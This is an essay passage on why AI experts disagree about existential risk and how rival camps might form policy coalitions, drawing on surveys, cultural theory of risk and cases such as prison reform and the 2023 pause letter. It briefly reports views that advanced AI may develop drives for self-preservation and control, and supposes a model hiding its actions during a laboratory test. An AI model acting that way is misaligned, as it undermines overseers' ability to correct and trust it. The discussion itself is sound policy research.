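For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field also attended. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

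Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Safety researchers rated the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" 1.29 on average, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry.

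Respondents who wanted human-level AI soon mostly leaned towards the view that people could turn it off, while those who never wanted it strongly disagreed. Different forecasts could explain this, because someone who expects to keep control has less reason to wait. Wanting AI soon may also make reassuring beliefs about control more appealing.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had, at most, heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the paper-clip example. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study it, which would produce the same correlation.

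In a small experiment on this point, the survey had each respondent read one of four short texts, ranging from a warning about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to a news article that didn't discuss human-level AI. None of the texts clearly changed respondents' views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments.

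Respondents also agreed on a good deal. Seventy-seven per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought safety work often slowed important progress and wasted time. The sample must therefore have included few people who think most restraint does harm. The AI ethics camp doesn't obviously fit into either cluster. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", a worry that makes sense whether AI is a tool or an agent.

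The survey included only about ten safety researchers and had a response rate of 10 per cent, so it can't establish how common either outlook is among experts. It is more useful for showing which beliefs go together. For example, respondents' views on whether AI systems could have welfare that matters had little connection with their other answers. Fifty-seven per cent thought some could, now or in the future. People who disagree about the moral status of machines therefore need not disagree about how dangerous they are.

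### Can a worldview produce a forecast?

So far the evidence suggests that forecasts and causal beliefs divide the camps more than values do, at least on how dangerous AI is. But people may believe a forecast partly because it suits their values. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed this idea into the cultural theory of risk in the early 1980s. They argued that people notice dangers when doing so supports the way of life they prefer. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* says that people form perceptions of risk that "reflect and reinforce" their commitment to that way of life.

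Cultural theory classifies ways of life along two dimensions. "Grid" is how far rules and ranks should govern what individuals do, and "group" is how strongly people should belong to a collective. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* sets out the four combinations. The last column of the table gives a typical tendency for each.

| Type | Grid | Group | Typical attitude to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
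| Hierarchical | High | High | Fears disorder, and trusts official experts to manage technology |
| Egalitarian | Low | High | Fears technologies that powerful institutions impose on others |
| Individualist | Low | Low | Fears restrictions on enterprise more than new technology |
| Fatalist | High | Low | Sees danger as largely beyond anyone's control |

The theory predicts that egalitarians will see more technological and environmental danger than hierarchists or individualists do, as *The role of worldviews in the governance of sustainable mobility* explains. Douglas and Wildavsky found that the Sierra Club, which was more hierarchical, was more willing to compromise between conservation and the economy than egalitarian groups such as Friends of the Earth, which stressed possible disasters.

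The theory fits two of the camps fairly well. Most accelerationists sound like individualists, and much of the ethics camp sounds egalitarian. The catastrophic-risk camp is harder to place. Its demand for licences and official evaluators looks hierarchical, but the camp grew partly out of a movement that wanted to remove political limits on human life. Fatalists are unlikely to be prominent in any camp, because people who think they can't affect the outcome have little reason to campaign.

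The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues turned cultural theory into a psychological account called cultural cognition. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2011) describes two scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. Kahan argues that one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but an unpopular opinion can lose them their friends' trust. In his view, people therefore benefit from accepting whatever evidence supports their group's position, and often do so without noticing.

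In 2012, Kahan and colleagues found that the Americans with the most scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were the most divided by worldview over climate change. If people's values shape their beliefs about AI in the same way, an effect called cultural cognition, then counting root disagreements can't rule out values as a cause of the divide. Two people might sincerely argue only about how fast AI will improve, even though their values led them to different forecasts. More technical education could then widen the gap.

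ACF researchers instead used cultural theory to measure deep core beliefs. In *Cultural Theory and the Measurement of Deep Core Beliefs*, Ripberger, Gupta and colleagues (2014), including ACF co-founder Hank Jenkins-Smith, complained that studies defined and measured the deep core inconsistently. They wanted a standard measure that would work with several research methods and in almost any policy field, and concluded that cultural theory met these criteria. In a companion paper, *Belief System Continuity and Change in Policy Advocacy Coalitions*, Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues (2014) considered whether cultural worldviews could also explain what holds coalitions together and why core beliefs resist change.

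A common scale would let researchers check whether a campaigner's stated principles about AI also shape their views on energy or medicine. Grid and group capture beliefs about markets, the state and authority, but they don't directly measure many beliefs that matter for AI, such as whether technology does good, whether future people count equally or whether humans should always stay in charge.

### Worldviews and attitudes to AI

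In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) examined whether cultural values influence attitudes to AI. They surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science about six policy-relevant uses of AI. They found that individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology were important influences. People who saw more benefit in AI were more willing to see it used, but perceived benefit did not drive their views on how to govern it.

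This is the most direct evidence that worldview matters to attitudes toward AI, and it suggests that people's views on regulation depend on more than how useful they expect AI to be. But the study infers causes from statistical patterns in survey answers, so it can't establish that the values came first. It also came out shortly before ChatGPT's release and covered particular uses of AI rather than the loss of human control.

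In more recent surveys, ordinary political ideology plays a smaller role. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked people to choose between hypothetical regulations. Respondents who saw AI as a risk were much more likely to prefer rules aimed at safety over rules aimed at innovation. Their fears had less effect on whether they wanted governments or companies to regulate AI, and left and right differed only modestly on that question. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing European Union regulation was adequate, and that ideology had little direct influence. Anthropic's 2026 comparison of its staff with the public also suggested that the two groups differed mainly in their expectations about AI.

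A weak link with left-right politics doesn't refute cultural theory, which predicts differences that a single political scale can miss. It also doesn't show where people's sense of risk comes from. None of these surveys separated the three camps, whose members have thought about AI far more than the average respondent and may hold their views for different reasons.

To test whether worldviews produce the camps' forecasts, researchers could measure the worldviews of people in each camp, record their forecasts, and then show everyone the same new test result. If members with different worldviews move their forecasts by similar amounts in the same direction, evidence shapes the forecasts more than worldviews do. If each camp accepts only the results that favour its side, better forecasts will do little to end the dispute.

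## Do deep core differences prevent alliances?

Groups that will never settle their argument can still campaign for the same law. Political scientists who study alliances in many other policy fields, especially climate, energy and land use, have found that allies don't need to share a worldview, although sharing one seems to help more than the advocacy coalition framework predicts.

### What the framework predicts

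In the framework, policy core beliefs hold a coalition together. Karimo, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Positions on Divisive Beliefs Explain Interorganizational Collaboration*, explain that deep core beliefs are too general to bring organisations together and secondary beliefs are too specific. For example, two organisations that distrust the state may still disagree about whether AI is dangerous, so distrust alone gives them nothing to campaign for together. If they agree only about a reporting deadline, they have no reason to keep meeting once a law has set one. On this account, deep core differences don't prevent an alliance if both sides reach the same view of the policy field for different reasons.

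Even so, as Schlager objected, groups that agree do not automatically campaign together. They have to find each other, settle on a plan, divide the costs and check that everyone does their share. *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (Satoh, Gronow and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the transaction costs of coordination. Organisations also have a reason to let others do the work. If twenty groups want the same bill and a campaign would cost each of them $50,000, a group that pays nothing still benefits if the bill passes.

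Many later studies tested for belief homophily, the tendency to work with people who hold similar beliefs. Satoh and colleagues quote a 2023 review that calls it one of the "most established findings" in ACF research. But the studies' findings differ on which beliefs matter, and few measure the deep core directly.

### Avoiding opponents

A policy field can split into two clusters because organisations seek out like-minded partners or because they avoid opponents. If they mainly seek agreement, allies need a good deal in common, but if they mainly avoid opponents, allies only need to find each other tolerable.

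Adam Henry, Mark Lubell and Michael McCoy examined whether deep core differences prevent alliances in *Belief systems and social capital as drivers of policy network structure* (2011). They surveyed influential people in land-use and transport planning in four regions of California. They used an exponential random graph model, which estimates what makes a link between two participants more likely while accounting for how links affect one another. For example, two people may work together because they have a partner in common, whatever they believe.

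According to Karimo and colleagues, the Californian study found that differences in belief discouraged collaboration more than similarities encouraged it. The effect seemed to come from people's beliefs as a whole, not mainly from their policy core beliefs. Brokers, who introduced their partners to one another, held the like-minded groups together. A broker may therefore make each side more tightly organised without connecting opponents.

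Even mild avoidance can divide a field. *Empirical Models of Social Learning in a Large, Evolving Network* compares this effect to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation. Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can separate by race if people slightly dislike being in the local minority, even if nobody wants to live only among people like themselves.

Suppose that half of all working relationships in a field cross the line between two equally large camps. Each year, organisations end a tenth of the relationships that cross the line and replace each one with a partner chosen at random. They never end a relationship within their own camp. After 20 years, the share of relationships that cross the line is

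0.5 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

It has fallen from 50 to 18 per cent, although nobody ever preferred their own side when choosing a new partner.

People probably choose allies partly because they are drawn to those with similar beliefs, and not only because they avoid those with different ones. In *Ideology, power, and the structure of policy networks* (2011), Henry found both tendencies among 506 people in five Californian regions.

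A third Californian study tests the deep core more directly because it concerns left-right politics. Gerber, Henry and Lubell's *Political Homophily and Collaboration in Regional Planning Networks* found that local governments were more likely to work together on regional planning if their residents had similar party loyalties and voting habits. Regional planning deals with matters such as roads and housing, where one might expect a shared practical problem to count for more than party. The result suggests that deep core beliefs may affect cooperation more than the framework assumes. But the study compared the politics of residents, not of the officials who chose the partners, and places that vote alike often have similar incomes and needs.

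Deep core beliefs can also affect who joins an alliance. A review for the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) cites 2010 research on coalitions in politically divided communities, where only one political side took part, especially early on. Beliefs in privacy, independence or individualism kept some groups away. This is a serious problem for building a broad alliance because the first members usually choose its name, demands and language, which may put off latecomers from the other side.

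### Which disagreements count?

Karimo and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had produced mixed results because researchers decided in advance which beliefs should matter. Their divisive beliefs hypothesis is that organisations work with those who agree with them on whatever is most in dispute. For example, if everyone in a field accepts that the climate is warming but the field is split over nuclear power, an organisation can use views on nuclear power, but not on warming, to identify who is on its side.

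Karimo and colleagues tested this with surveys of 753 organisations involved in climate policy in Australia, Brazil, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Portugal, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan. Each organisation named its long-term partners and rated its agreement with between 30 and 67 statements, depending on the country. The researchers counted the ten statements with the widest spread of answers in each country as its divisive beliefs. They then compared the effect of these beliefs with the effects of general beliefs about values and facts and of beliefs about policy instruments such as carbon taxes.

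| Agreement on | Countries where it predicted collaboration | Countries where it had the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| The ten most divisive beliefs | 10 of 11 | 5 |
| General values and facts | 10 of 11 | 2 |
| Policy instruments | 8 of 11 | 2 |

In Australia and Ireland, two kinds of belief tied for the largest effect. In Finland, the odds of collaboration were about 2.6 times as high for the pair of organisations that agreed most on divisive beliefs as for the pair that agreed least. For general beliefs, the odds were about 1.8 times as high.

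The hypothesis did slightly better than its rivals. Divisive beliefs had the largest effect in fewer than half of the countries, and the three measures overlap because the researchers drew the ten statements from the other two groups. The study also had no separate measure of deep core beliefs. Its most useful result may be how much the disputes varied between countries. Nuclear power was among the most divisive subjects in nine countries, but not in Germany, which had just decided to close its reactors, or in Portugal, which had none. A belief can evidently stop dividing people without anyone changing their mind, if events leave no decision to make.

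The American climate debate of 2007 and 2008 shows that people can agree on a measure while disagreeing about almost everything behind it. In *Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs and Climate Change Policy in the United States*, Kukkonen, Ylä-Anttila and Broadbent analysed 1,410 statements by 332 organisations in three national newspapers. They found three coalitions, which they named economy, ecology and science. The coalitions differed over whether human activity was changing the climate, whether the environment should come before the economy, and whether government should regulate industry.

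Yet cap and trade had support in all three. Under this policy, the government limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell the right to emit. Environmentalists like the cap, and people who favour markets like the trading. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but it failed in the Senate, and opinion on climate change then became more polarised.

Kukkonen and colleagues chose those two years because some consensus was emerging, so the case shows what is possible but not how common it is. They also studied what organisations told newspapers, which doesn't establish that any of them worked together. Still, the case shows that agreement on an instrument can leave underlying disagreements unsettled, since those about science and regulation were still there when the political mood changed.

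### Old contacts and new issues

When an issue is new, organisations often don't know who their allies are. Ingold, Fischer and Cairney studied such a case in 2014 in *Drivers for policy agreement in nascent subsystems*, when European governments were just beginning to consider fracking, which extracts gas by forcing liquid into rock. The researchers surveyed organisations involved in policy nationally in the United Kingdom and in the Swiss cantons of Neuchâtel and Bern. The three networks had 34, 30 and 23 members, and about half to two thirds of them replied.

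Each organisation marked which others it agreed with about how to regulate fracking and which it had worked with closely on earlier issues. The researchers classified green groups and left-wing parties as sharing one ideology, and business groups and right-wing parties as sharing another. The table, converted from their estimates, shows how many times higher the odds of reported agreement were when two organisations had something in common.

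| What two organisations had in common | United Kingdom | Neuchâtel | Bern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier collaboration | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Left-green ideology | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pro-business ideology | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Earlier collaboration had a clear effect in all three places. Left-green ideology had a clear effect in the United Kingdom and Neuchâtel, where companies had proposed drilling projects that left-green groups could oppose together. Pairs of pro-business organisations showed no clear tendency to agree in any of the three places, and in Bern they were less likely to agree than other pairs. Some pro-business organisations wanted to promote fracking, some worried about its risks, and some conventional gas companies feared its bad reputation would damage theirs.

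Ingold and colleagues conclude that organisations facing a new issue rely far more on former contacts than on shared ideology. That fits the Swiss cantons better than the United Kingdom, where earlier collaboration and left-green ideology had almost the same effect. Familiarity may also explain part of the apparent effect of contacts. Organisations that didn't know another's position left the question blank, and the researchers counted a blank as no agreement. An organisation is more likely to know a former partner's position, and therefore to report agreeing with it.

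Even on this more modest reading, contacts matter for alliances. Organisations need to know each other's positions before they can join forces, and a former partner has already shown whether it keeps its promises. However, the study measured agreement about policy, which falls short of a joint campaign. Ingold and colleagues regard such agreement as a first step towards one.

### Can cooperation change beliefs?

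A one-time survey can't show whether organisations chose partners who already agreed with them or came to agree through working together. As Henry, Dietz and Sweeney explain in *Coevolution of Networks and Beliefs in U.S. Environmental Risk Policy*, both processes produce groups of partners with similar beliefs. This matters to anyone considering an awkward alliance, because if cooperation changes beliefs, partners who start far apart may not stay that way.

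Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, followed Swiss climate policy for almost two decades to separate the two. The Swiss government had tried for years to tax carbon emissions, and voters rejected one version of its climate law in 2021 before approving another in 2023. Surveys in 2004–05, 2010–11 and 2022 recorded which organisations worked together. Kammerer and Ingold coded the organisations' beliefs from the written positions they sent to the government during consultations in 2004, 2009 and 2022. Seventy-nine organisations appeared in the data at least once.

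Organisations with similar beliefs became more likely to coordinate. Coordination also affected beliefs, but only indirectly. An organisation's beliefs tended to move closer to those of others that already thought like its partner, and there was no sign that the two partners simply grew more alike. For instance, if a business association worked with a centrist party that shared the views of an engineering institute, the association's views would tend to move closer to the institute's.

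The Swiss results contradict the framework on one point. Agreement on secondary beliefs, such as whether to tax motor fuel, encouraged coordination about as much as agreement on policy core beliefs did. Kammerer and Ingold suggest that years of negotiating over details may bring organisations together and eventually narrow their differences in the policy core. Relationships were also unstable. Only about a tenth of the links found in either of the first two surveys appeared in both, though the lists of organisations had changed too.

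Kammerer and Ingold left out deep core beliefs because an official submission about a carbon tax seldom reveals them. So their study offers no evidence that cooperation changes anyone's view of markets, the state or whose welfare counts. Switzerland is also an unusually favourable setting, since political opponents there are expected to compromise.

### Coalitions built on identity

Some coalitions do form directly around the deep core. Weible and colleagues propose the term "deep core coalitions" for groups that operate across politics as a whole instead of within one policy field. Their four examples concern transgender identity, traditionalist identity, rural identity and abortion. Members of such a group share an identity or a view of how people should live, so they may campaign together on schools one year and on medicine the next.

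In 2021 Colorado's governor proclaimed a "MeatOut" day, on which residents could try going without meat. Participation was voluntary, but the proclamation caused a furious reaction in areas that depend on cattle. *Understanding coalitions' emotion-belief expressions and rural identity* found that the rural side expressed negative emotions and deep core beliefs rooted in rural identity, while the urban side relied mainly on policy core beliefs and expressed more positive emotions.

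The two sides were therefore arguing about somewhat different things. Someone who supported the day because eating less meat is good for the climate could have offered to change the date or mention local farmers. Neither concession would have answered people who believed that the governor looked down on their way of life, because a perceived insult leaves little detail to compromise on.

Deep core coalitions have been proposed and illustrated with examples, but researchers have not yet tested how common they are or how long they last. The idea still exposes a gap in the Goldilocks argument. A belief in liberty may be too general to organise a campaign, but people who share an identity already know each other through churches, clubs, media and friendships. Those contacts reduce the obstacles that Schlager described.

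### An alliance across left and right

The United States held more than two million people in prisons and jails in the early 2010s, and campaigners on the left and right had come to think this was a failure. Their cooperation led to the First Step Act, which President Trump signed in December 2018.

The left, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for American Progress, saw racial injustice as the main problem. Federal law had long punished a given weight of crack cocaine as severely as 100 times that weight of powder cocaine, and most people convicted over crack were Black. Congress had reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010, but not for people already in prison. Many on the left also thought that poverty caused much crime and that government should spend more to relieve it.

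The right had several reasons. Libertarians, including the network of donors around the industrialist Charles Koch, saw imprisonment as the harshest power a state has over its citizens. Fiscal conservatives thought prisons were expensive and produced poor results. In 2007 Texas spent $241 million on treatment and alternatives to custody instead of a projected sum of about $2 billion on new prisons. Evangelicals in groups such as Prison Fellowship believed that wrongdoers could be redeemed.

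The two sides disagreed about the proper size of government, the causes of crime and the importance of race, all of which matter far beyond prisons. But they agreed that some federal sentences were too long and that prisons should do more to prepare people for release. In 2015 groups from both sides, including Koch Industries and the Center for American Progress, acted on this agreement by backing a joint organisation, the Coalition for Public Safety.

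They soon disagreed over a proposal to make prosecutors prove criminal intent for a wider range of federal offences. Many conservatives wanted this as protection against an overbearing state. Many liberals, and the Obama administration, thought it would help companies escape punishment for fraud and pollution. The disagreement was one reason a larger sentencing bill stalled in 2016. Neither side had changed its view of prisons, but the proposal had brought their beliefs about business and government into the negotiations.

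The First Step Act left out criminal intent, and it also passed despite a dispute within the left. In May 2018 the ACLU and other civil rights groups opposed the House version because it did not reduce sentences and relied on a risk assessment tool that they feared would be racially biased. The Senate then added several sentence reductions and applied the 2010 crack cocaine reform to people already in prison. Many of the critics came to support the bill, and the final version passed 87 to 12 in the Senate and 358 to 36 in the House.

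Trust within each side helped as much as trust between them. In their 2016 book *Prison Break*, the political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles argued that conservatives accepted criminal justice reform largely because people with strong conservative credentials told them it was a conservative cause. A conservative who feared betraying their own side could follow Prison Fellowship or the Texas campaign Right on Crime without appearing to follow the ACLU. Deep core differences are less of an obstacle when each side has its own respected advocates for the shared measure.

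The First Step Act is still in force, though enthusiasm for it has faded. Around 4,000 people have had their crack sentences reduced and tens of thousands have left federal prison under it. But murders rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020, and calls to "defund the police" made it politically riskier for conservatives to be associated with the left. A bill to end the remaining sentencing difference between crack and powder cocaine passed the House in 2021 by 361 to 66 but did not pass the Senate. In 2023 Ron DeSantis, who had voted for the House version of the First Step Act as a congressman, called the law a "jailbreak bill" and promised to seek its repeal.

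Narrower cooperation continued in 2024, when Congress passed a bipartisan law for independent inspection of federal prisons. The allies could agree on shortening particular sentences and inspecting prisons, but they never agreed on why people commit crimes or what should replace prison. Their alliance is also only one success, and a fair estimate of how often such alliances work would have to include attempts that collapsed before outsiders noticed them.

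### When a deep core difference matters

The evidence suggests that deep core differences matter most when the measure being negotiated forces the allies to discuss them. The ACLU and the Koch network did not have to agree about corporate crime to support shorter prison sentences, but they did to support a rule on criminal intent. Allies can often remove such a subject from a bill, but this is harder when they want to create a regulator, because officials will go on making decisions for years after the bill passes, and the allies may want opposite decisions.

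The political system also affects how much difference allies must tolerate. Satoh and colleagues compared 551 organisations involved in climate policy in nine countries, using much of the same data as the eleven-country study. In majoritarian democracies, where one party can often govern alone, organisations were more likely to work with others that shared their beliefs. In consensus democracies, where a major change usually needs several parties, partners' beliefs differed more. The level of disagreement in each country did not explain this pattern. However, the pattern was weaker when Finland or South Korea was excluded, and Japan and India didn't fit it well.

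Satoh and colleagues also expect "coalitions of convenience" between organisations with different beliefs and goals to be short-lived. They offer this as background rather than as a result, and the prison reform alliance only partly supports it. A short alliance may be enough if it produces a law that is hard to repeal, but it is less useful to people who must defend a regulator's budget every year.

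Not all of these findings carry over to AI policy. Neither multi-country study included the United States, where much of the argument over AI takes place. The United States is also hard to place in the comparison, because two parties dominate its politics but its Senate and federal system often require wide agreement. This evidence alone isn't enough to predict whether American AI campaigners will be more or less tolerant of unlikely partners than Finnish climate campaigners.

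Climate policy also differs in that nearly all the organisations in the eleven countries accepted that human activity is warming the planet, so they argued about who should act and how. Organisations concerned with AI still disagree about whether the gravest danger is real. If the divisive beliefs hypothesis is right, they may currently choose partners who share their forecasts, and could regroup around deeper questions about markets or human control once they agree on those forecasts. Greater agreement about the danger might then break up some alliances and make new ones possible.

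The research on fracking is probably the best guide, because AI policy is also new and its organisations often have to guess what others want. Many people in the catastrophic-risk camp know staff at the leading AI companies through shared forums, fellowships and past jobs, while the ethics camp developed separately, around different conferences. The catastrophic-risk camp may therefore find it easier to approach a company whose interests conflict with its demands than an ethics organisation that wants some of the same rules.

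## Can the camps work together without agreeing on the reasons?

People often support the same law for conflicting reasons. One supporter of a law protecting endangered species may think animals have rights, another that God made people stewards of nature, and a third that a rare plant might yield a medicine. In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", meaning agreement on what to do among people who disagree about the reasons.

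Sunstein thought that courts and legislatures depend on such agreements. Judges with opposite philosophies have to decide cases, and they can often agree on a result and a narrow justification for it. By not ruling on first principles, they also show the losing side some respect, because it loses one decision without being told that its deepest convictions are false. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is a famous example of such an agreement. According to the philosopher Jacques Maritain, a participant in the discussions behind it said that the group agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

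### Applying the idea to AI

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed agreements of this kind between scholars who focus on AI's near-term effects and those who focus on its long-term ones. The two groups roughly match the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk camps. Stix and Maas set two conditions. The disagreement must be one that nobody is likely to resolve soon, and the parties must share a practical problem that needs urgent action.

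Stix and Maas give AI-generated disinformation as one example. An ethics researcher may want rules against it because it harms people and democracies now. A safety researcher may want the same rules because a society that can't agree on basic facts will cope badly with more dangerous systems later. Both groups also have reason to restrict tools that covertly shape what people believe. Ethics researchers fear surveillance and manipulation by companies, while safety researchers fear that some future generation could use such tools to fix its own values in place forever. Stix and Maas also list norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and military AI, on which the Future of Life Institute had already worked with campaigners against present-day weapons.

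Accelerationists don't meet the second condition, because they deny that most of these restrictions are urgently needed. Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal assumes urgency and that others might dispute this assumption. Their argument therefore supports an alliance between the other two camps but has little bearing on one with accelerationists.

Proponents of cooperation cite three historical cases. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on standards for recombinant DNA research, and scientists who opposed anti-missile systems helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003 and may have lost influence as a result. Three selected cases can't establish how often unity helps. The scientists in the missile campaign also agreed on concrete goals and spent years building relationships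 with officials and with their Soviet counterparts, which is much more than setting reasons aside.

Critics say incompletely theorized agreements fail once somebody has to settle the details. Suppose both camps support a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. An official must then decide whether a biased hiring tool counts as one, and whether a model that hides its actions during a laboratory test does. The law's text doesn't answer either question, so the official needs to know the law's purpose, which its supporters agreed not to discuss.

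Stix and Maas accept much of this. They warn that such an agreement can be brittle, because the parties may not know where it will break down. They see it as a stopgap, and think a hasty deal on one policy could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Their worst case is a principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement and commits nobody to anything. They recommend tying agreements to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. That would help, although the parties could then argue sooner, over which tests to include.

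How much an agreement achieves also depends on what the parties do together. Signing a joint statement takes a few minutes and requires no further contact. Groups can also oppose the same bill separately, each mobilising its own supporters. Sustained coordination, which is part of the definition of a coalition in the advocacy coalition framework, takes much more work.

### The pause letter of March 2023

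In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made a popular image generator. Yoshua Bengio also signed. The signatories also wanted new regulators, independent audits, labels for synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI, all of which an ethics researcher could support.

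But the letter also gave reasons. As reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), it asks whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of ever-larger language models.

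Those four researchers answered within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including systems to distinguish real from synthetic media, and agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. But they rejected nearly all the reasoning behind the proposal. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm, and associated the institute with a vision of enhanced posthumans colonising space. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. They did not want to leave the decisions to academics either, because they considered many academics financially dependent on Silicon Valley.

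The one-page reply therefore raised the questions of whose welfare counts, who deserves a hearing and what should become of human beings. Margaret Mitchell added in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, which gave critics another reason to distrust the letter.

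This was a poor test of Sunstein's idea, because the organisers published the contested reasons with the request. A shorter letter might have caused less offence, but the two sides also disagreed about the measure itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. Those were the systems the four researchers thought were hurting people. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products did, and a pause would have required neither.

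The letter led to little cooperation. The leading laboratories did not pause, and signing it did not commit anyone to do anything. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier the same month. The two groups shared several policy demands, but the letter did not lead to a joint campaign for them.

### How separate are the research communities?

The four researchers and the letter's organisers belonged to largely different professional circles. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate such circles are in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords to classify each as safety, ethics or a mixture. They then mapped the collaborations among 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

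About 83 per cent of the collaborations stayed within a community. Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9 per cent of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could be connected in five or fewer steps from one co-author to the next. The figure would be 21.5 per cent if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random among the same authors, so the separation is real but far from complete.

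Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the communities are fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between them. But the figure is still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, which weakens this evidence and suggests that a few prolific authors hold the whole network together regardless of field. Roytburg and Miller classify 51 per cent of the authors in the network as having a mixed record. This gives some support to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), who call the division between ethics and safety a false binary in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*. However, the classification relies on keywords, which are a crude guide to a person's outlook, and one stray term is enough to make an author count as mixed.

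In a March 2026 comparison of 3,550 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers share worries about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Both want AI systems that people can understand, but ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone can be held to account when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. On governance, ethics researchers emphasise liability and safety researchers emphasise technical reliability. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects in designing it, a method almost completely absent from the safety papers.

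The language of AI safety and AI ethics papers has been growing more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more similar. One person assigned all the categories in their study, which deliberately left out conflicts between political and moral philosophies. Their results are good evidence that the two fields share problems, but they don't show that researchers in both would accept the same solution.

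Ethics researchers and safety researchers could both support a law requiring companies to disclose their training data, but for different reasons. Ethics researchers want to know where the data came from, partly to find out whether a company took people's work or private information. Safety researchers want to know how the data affects a model's capabilities. These different reasons could lead them to disagree about who should see the disclosures. A confidential report to government evaluators might satisfy a safety researcher who fears that publication would help others build dangerous models, but it would be of little use to an artist who wants to know whether a company copied their paintings.

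Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the fields can deal with such tensions: attacking each other, refusing to engage, sharing a venue while pursuing separate agendas, and "critical bridging". In critical bridging, people work on common problems while openly recording what they can't agree on. This goes further than an incompletely theorized agreement, because the parties have to discuss their reasons. It might produce sturdier agreements, but it takes time that campaigners facing a vote in Congress seldom have.

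### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* explains that supporters, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted consistent national rules instead of differing state ones. Opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an alliance of left-wing Democrats such as Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon.

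Members of this group differed on most of the deep core beliefs that divide American politics. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's programme *War Room*, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was among the "most blasphemous endeavors" possible. The investor Roger McNamee blamed decades of favouring capital over everyone else, and dismissed talk of existential risk as a way to raise money. Civil rights groups wanted to keep state protections against discrimination. Most of the Republican governors mainly wanted to defend their states' powers.

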